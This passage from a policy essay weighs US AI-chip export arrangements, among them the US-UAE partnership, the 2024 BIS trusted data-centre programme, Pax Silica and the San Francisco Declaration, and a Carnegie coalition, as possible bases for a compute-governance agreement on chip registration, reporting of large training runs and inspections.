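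If the Brazilian developer had instead exceeded a training limit, the United States probably could not cut off the supply, because Chavez's reasons for a cut-off do not include breaking a safety rule. A compute scheme would have to add such a reason, for example by allowing a cut-off if a host refused to investigate an unreported run above the threshold.

Chavez's list of reasons for a cut-off also ends with "similar damaging actions", which an administration could interpret very broadly. His rules seem to let American officials judge whether a reason applies, so a host country would want somebody else to review the decision.

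A joint panel could review decisions to cut off chip access, and there is a precedent for such outside review. In 2006 The New York Times revealed that the US Treasury was collecting European payment data from SWIFT. Allied governments then obtained limits on the programme, with European oversight of each US request for data.

Even a statute might not protect a panel that judges complaints. Chavez notes that a recent Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, makes presidential control over personnel a concern, so a law would have to protect the panel's members as well as the rules they apply. European or Japanese members would help, since a US president could not dismiss them.

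Chavez thinks a public promise has some force even before it becomes law, because breaking it without good reason would damage the United States' reputation. This is plausible, but the UAE is the only host for which he describes such a promise about chips.

### The promise to the UAE

The arrangement with the UAE began with a corporate deal in 2024, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati AI company, which had promised to stop buying Chinese equipment. The two governments later set their own terms in the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to Chavez, these include security standards, audits and joint oversight, and the UAE can keep buying American chips as long as it meets the security terms. After the partnership's first working group met in spring 2026, officials called this promise "ironclad".

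The export rules are less generous to Emirati companies than that word suggests. In July 2026 BIS, the US export-control agency, moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries but kept a licence requirement for advanced AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the buyers that are exempt:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
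- eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and Core42, for 270 days

The approval of the two Emirati companies will end on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval, and BIS would decide applications case by case. The American companies have no such deadline. The promise of chip access is therefore less secure for the company building the Abu Dhabi campus than for American companies running chips in the UAE.

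The November 2026 rule kept an exemption for approved buyers in the UAE, according to Holland & Knight, while it tightened controls on Southeast Asia. This is mild evidence that the promise will hold. A stronger test will come in April, or whenever the two governments seriously disagree.

Other hosts cannot easily copy the deal because its detailed conditions are secret. In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, the Saudi state company, allowing each to buy the computing power of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that the Commerce Department required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but that people familiar with the agreements would not say what these were. If each processor counts as 2 to 2.5 H100s, either company could complete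 a run of 10^26 FLOP in five or six weeks. No condition made public would require it to report that run.

It is also hard to tell what persuaded the United States. The UAE had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion there, and BIS cited the two countries' military partnership when it eased the rules. A poorer host that offered only good regulation might not get the same terms.

### An earlier offer that included inspections

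The programme for trusted data centres that BIS opened in 2024 came closer to a compute scheme. According to Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*, applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, agree to regular reports and admit US government inspectors. BIS would also limit the type and quantity of chips that each site could receive.

These conditions resemble three of the host duties, although BIS's stated concern was whether anyone was diverting the chips, not the size of a customer's training run. They show that American officials were willing to ask for inspections abroad in return for chips. But BIS abolished the programme in November 2026, two years after it began. A data centre that had reorganised its business to qualify would have gained little from doing so, which is a good reason for a host to want an agreement with a fixed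 term.

### Export packages and the trusted-partner channel

The American AI Exports Program gives diplomatic and financial support to selected packages of American AI technology for foreign buyers. Chavez suggests using it to test his proposed rules. Each deal would bind the US government to limits on cut-offs and on access to data, and require the companies to provide safeguards such as encryption keys held by the customer, access logs and a way to move to another supplier. Most of these safeguards already exist, but companies could no longer withdraw them at will.

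Chavez proposes a pilot of a few European projects, aimed at the stricter levels of the EU's cloud bill, under which the European Commission can recognise a non-European owner's home country as safe. He thinks the Commission would have grounds to recognise the United States if it accepted binding limits on its power to interrupt a service. That may be optimistic, because the United States would still have that power, and the Commission would have to accept that the limits were strong enough.

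The same contracts could require an operator to register its chips, identify large customers and report large runs. This would be quicker than passing a law in every host country, but it would cover only sites in the programme. Chavez expects most allies to keep buying American technology through ordinary commercial channels, so the rules would miss most data centres unless governments extended them.

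The trusted-partner channel is much less developed. Some G7 leaders reportedly discussed it after the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models, as a way to restore access to models for vetted allies and companies. Chavez does not report that anyone set it up. A similar channel for chips could require companies to report large runs as part of the vetting. It would be more useful to a host country if it prevented cut-offs instead of only shortening them.

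### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, has many of the right members for a compute scheme but promises them very little. At its first summit, in Washington in December 2025, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the declaration with the United States, while the Netherlands and the UAE attended but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. Both had joined by June 2026, when The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed them as members. The European Commission signed for the EU that month.

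ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts 25 signatories to the main declaration by August 2026. People sometimes confuse the declaration with a separate statement on expanding access to AI, which has 35 signatories.

Pax Silica's founding members said they would look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI* reports that they also planned to build trusted technology, including data centres and AI models. These are broad intentions, and no member has to supply chips to another.

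#### Europe's objections

In November 2026 the United States proposed a further declaration to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l’UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* (2026) explains the objections in more detail.

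Some governments wanted objective criteria for "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". They feared that without such criteria, the US government could introduce new restrictions and expect its allies to follow. They had in mind the AI Diffusion Rule, which had treated some EU members differently from others.

The Commission disliked the Trump administration's name for AI, "superintelligence", because the AI Act already defines artificial intelligence and a second term could cause legal confusion. It proposed a note to clarify that "superintelligence" meant artificial intelligence in the EU.

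The third objection was to a proposed working group on rules that favour innovation. EU governments worried that the United States would use it to press for changes to European law, including the AI Act. If the group weakened the Act's training-compute threshold, it would be harder to agree on a common threshold.

#### What the signatories agreed

On 15 November ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the declaration.

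The EU was not among them. Its governments had authorised the Commission to negotiate only four days earlier. As of 16 November, the EU, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to sign within days, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*.

The signed text deals with only one of the three European objections. A footnote defines "super intelligence" as "artificial intelligence" for some participants, which is close to what the Commission wanted. The definition of sensitive technologies is still very broad. It includes goods, software, materials and knowledge whose loss could give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". An ASML machine or an engineer's expertise could qualify. The text also keeps the working group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

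The declaration is not binding. The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but do not promise chips to anyone. Signing gave Singapore little protection from export controls. The day after the ceremony, BIS released the rule that made Singapore one of five countries for which most buyers need a licence, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows.

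Pax Silica could still be a useful place to prepare an agreement. One of its five proposed working groups would cover the security and resilience of AI, and participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Six months would be enough time to agree on a standard form for registering AI chips. However, the discussions in San Francisco included protecting models from attack, which is quite different from limiting what developers train.

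#### Membership of a rival organisation

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its 37 members include Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. In a leaked letter reported in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026), the State Department warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, but Kazakhstan has joined both.

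If the United States made this a condition for chip access, it would exclude three of the five countries it considers most likely to let chips reach China. A register would be particularly useful in those three countries. A safety scheme does not need the condition, since a country can report training runs to an international body whatever other organisations it belongs to.

### Carnegie's coalition of democracies

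Phillips-Robins and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment, propose a coalition in which democracies build AI infrastructure together. Members would approve each other's investments faster and cooperate on supplies such as critical minerals. They would also jointly research AI safety and security, and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting.

In Carnegie's model, a one-year delay costs a US site about $550 million, so approval six months sooner might be worth around $300 million to a company. The researchers suggest that governments reserve fast approval for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid improvements.

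A host could add chip registration and reports of large runs to those conditions. The bargain would be between the host and the operator, so the host would not need a promise from Washington. It would work best in countries like Germany, where approval is slow and the government can offer to speed it up. The coalition's members would need to set the same conditions, or companies might choose the host with the weakest ones.

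If the Carnegie researchers are right that sunk investment makes a company easier to bargain with, even a host with a small share of the world's chips should gain some influence over the operators on its territory. That host would have much less influence over the supply of chips, unless it acted with other hosts or made something chip factories need.

The coalition would leave out the UAE, which comes first in Carnegie's own ranking of places to build. Developers could then move restricted work to Abu Dhabi, so the coalition would be a poor basis for limiting training. It seems better suited to research and sharing incident reports, which democracies could start without waiting for anyone else.

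### Whether these offers could carry the host duties

The table compares the conditions of each arrangement with the five host duties. The last column is a judgement about what each arrangement would need before it could serve a compute scheme.

| Arrangement | Closest host duties | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US-UAE partnership | Customer checks and inspections, through its security terms and audits | Published terms and reports of large runs |
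| Data-centre programme of 2024 | Customer checks, reporting and inspections | BIS would have to revive it and ask about training |
| American AI Exports Program | None yet, though contracts could include the first four | Safety terms, and a way to cover other sites |
| Trusted-partner channel | Customer checks, through vetting | A formal agreement that covers chips |
| Pax Silica | None yet | Binding duties and a supply promise |
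| Carnegie's coalition | Reporting, through its incident standards | Reports before an accident happens |

None of them is close to enforcing a cap or halt. A host would have little reason to accept either while American developers were exempt at home.

### A first agreement with Europe and Japan

An agreement with Europe and Japan could start with reporting, which would cost them little. The two hosts could agree to:

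- register every site above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, including its AI chips
- have operators identify their large customers, using the records that the November 2026 rule already makes them collect
- have developers report any run above 10^26 FLOP, with the EU free to keep its lower threshold
- test inspections at a few sites that receive public money, with European or Japanese officials in charge

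In return, the United States would promise not to impose new licence requirements on chips for registered sites, except for reasons listed in the agreement. It would give notice before any cut-off and allow time to correct the problem. A joint panel would review disputes, and chip deliveries would continue during the review except in an emergency. American developers would have to file the same reports at home.

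Penalties should fall on the operator before the country. If the Osaka operator hid a large training run, the United States could stop its next chip delivery while other Japanese companies went on buying chips. Japan would lose its guarantee only if it refused to investigate. This would protect companies that had done nothing wrong and give the Japanese government a reason to enforce the rules.

For its part, Europe could offer to recognise American cloud companies under the cloud bill once the limits on cut-offs were binding, which would open part of the public market to them. Japan could offer earlier consultation on its own controls on chip-making materials. Concessions on both sides would make the agreement look less like a list of American demands.

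A sensible first agreement would leave out a cap, because none of the governments could enforce one without being able to trust the others' information. Reports and trial inspections would show whether that trust was justified.

### Objections to offers

Offers can reward countries for waiting. Singapore signed the original Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 while the UAE waited, yet the UAE now has better access to chips. The UAE's money and military ties probably explain more of the difference than its timing, but other hosts may conclude that joining late gets them better terms. The agreement could discourage this by giving existing members any better terms that a later member obtained. The United States would then have a reason to refuse special favours, since it would have to extend them to every member.

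Another objection is that guaranteed supplies would spread chips to more countries and leave the United States with less to withhold. For example, the United States might promise a host the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in ten equal quarterly deliveries. If the host left after a year, it would keep 40,000 and could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks. Smaller deliveries would reduce this risk but make the promise less valuable to a host that needed to fill a large data centre quickly.

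Critics in Europe worry more about dependence. *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a Mediapart article republished by infoLibre, calls the EU's membership a kind of advanced vassalage. That is too strong, since the declaration is not binding, but the worry extends well beyond the press. In December 2026 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. At the same event in Paris, ASML and the French AI company Mistral pledged to develop European computing capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

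Chavez replies that allies will build their own infrastructure whatever Washington does. If the United States limits its power to cut them off, he argues, they can build with American technology and will have less reason to replace it. This is a good argument for binding promises, though they would plainly serve America's commercial interest as well.

Offers are most dangerous for hosts when they require giving up other suppliers. G42 promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain has said it will not buy Huawei's equipment. A host that gives up other suppliers will lose more if the United States later cuts it off, so accepting one offer could make the host easier to threaten. An agreement could let hosts keep buying from other chipmakers, but the United States would then have less reason to make the offer.
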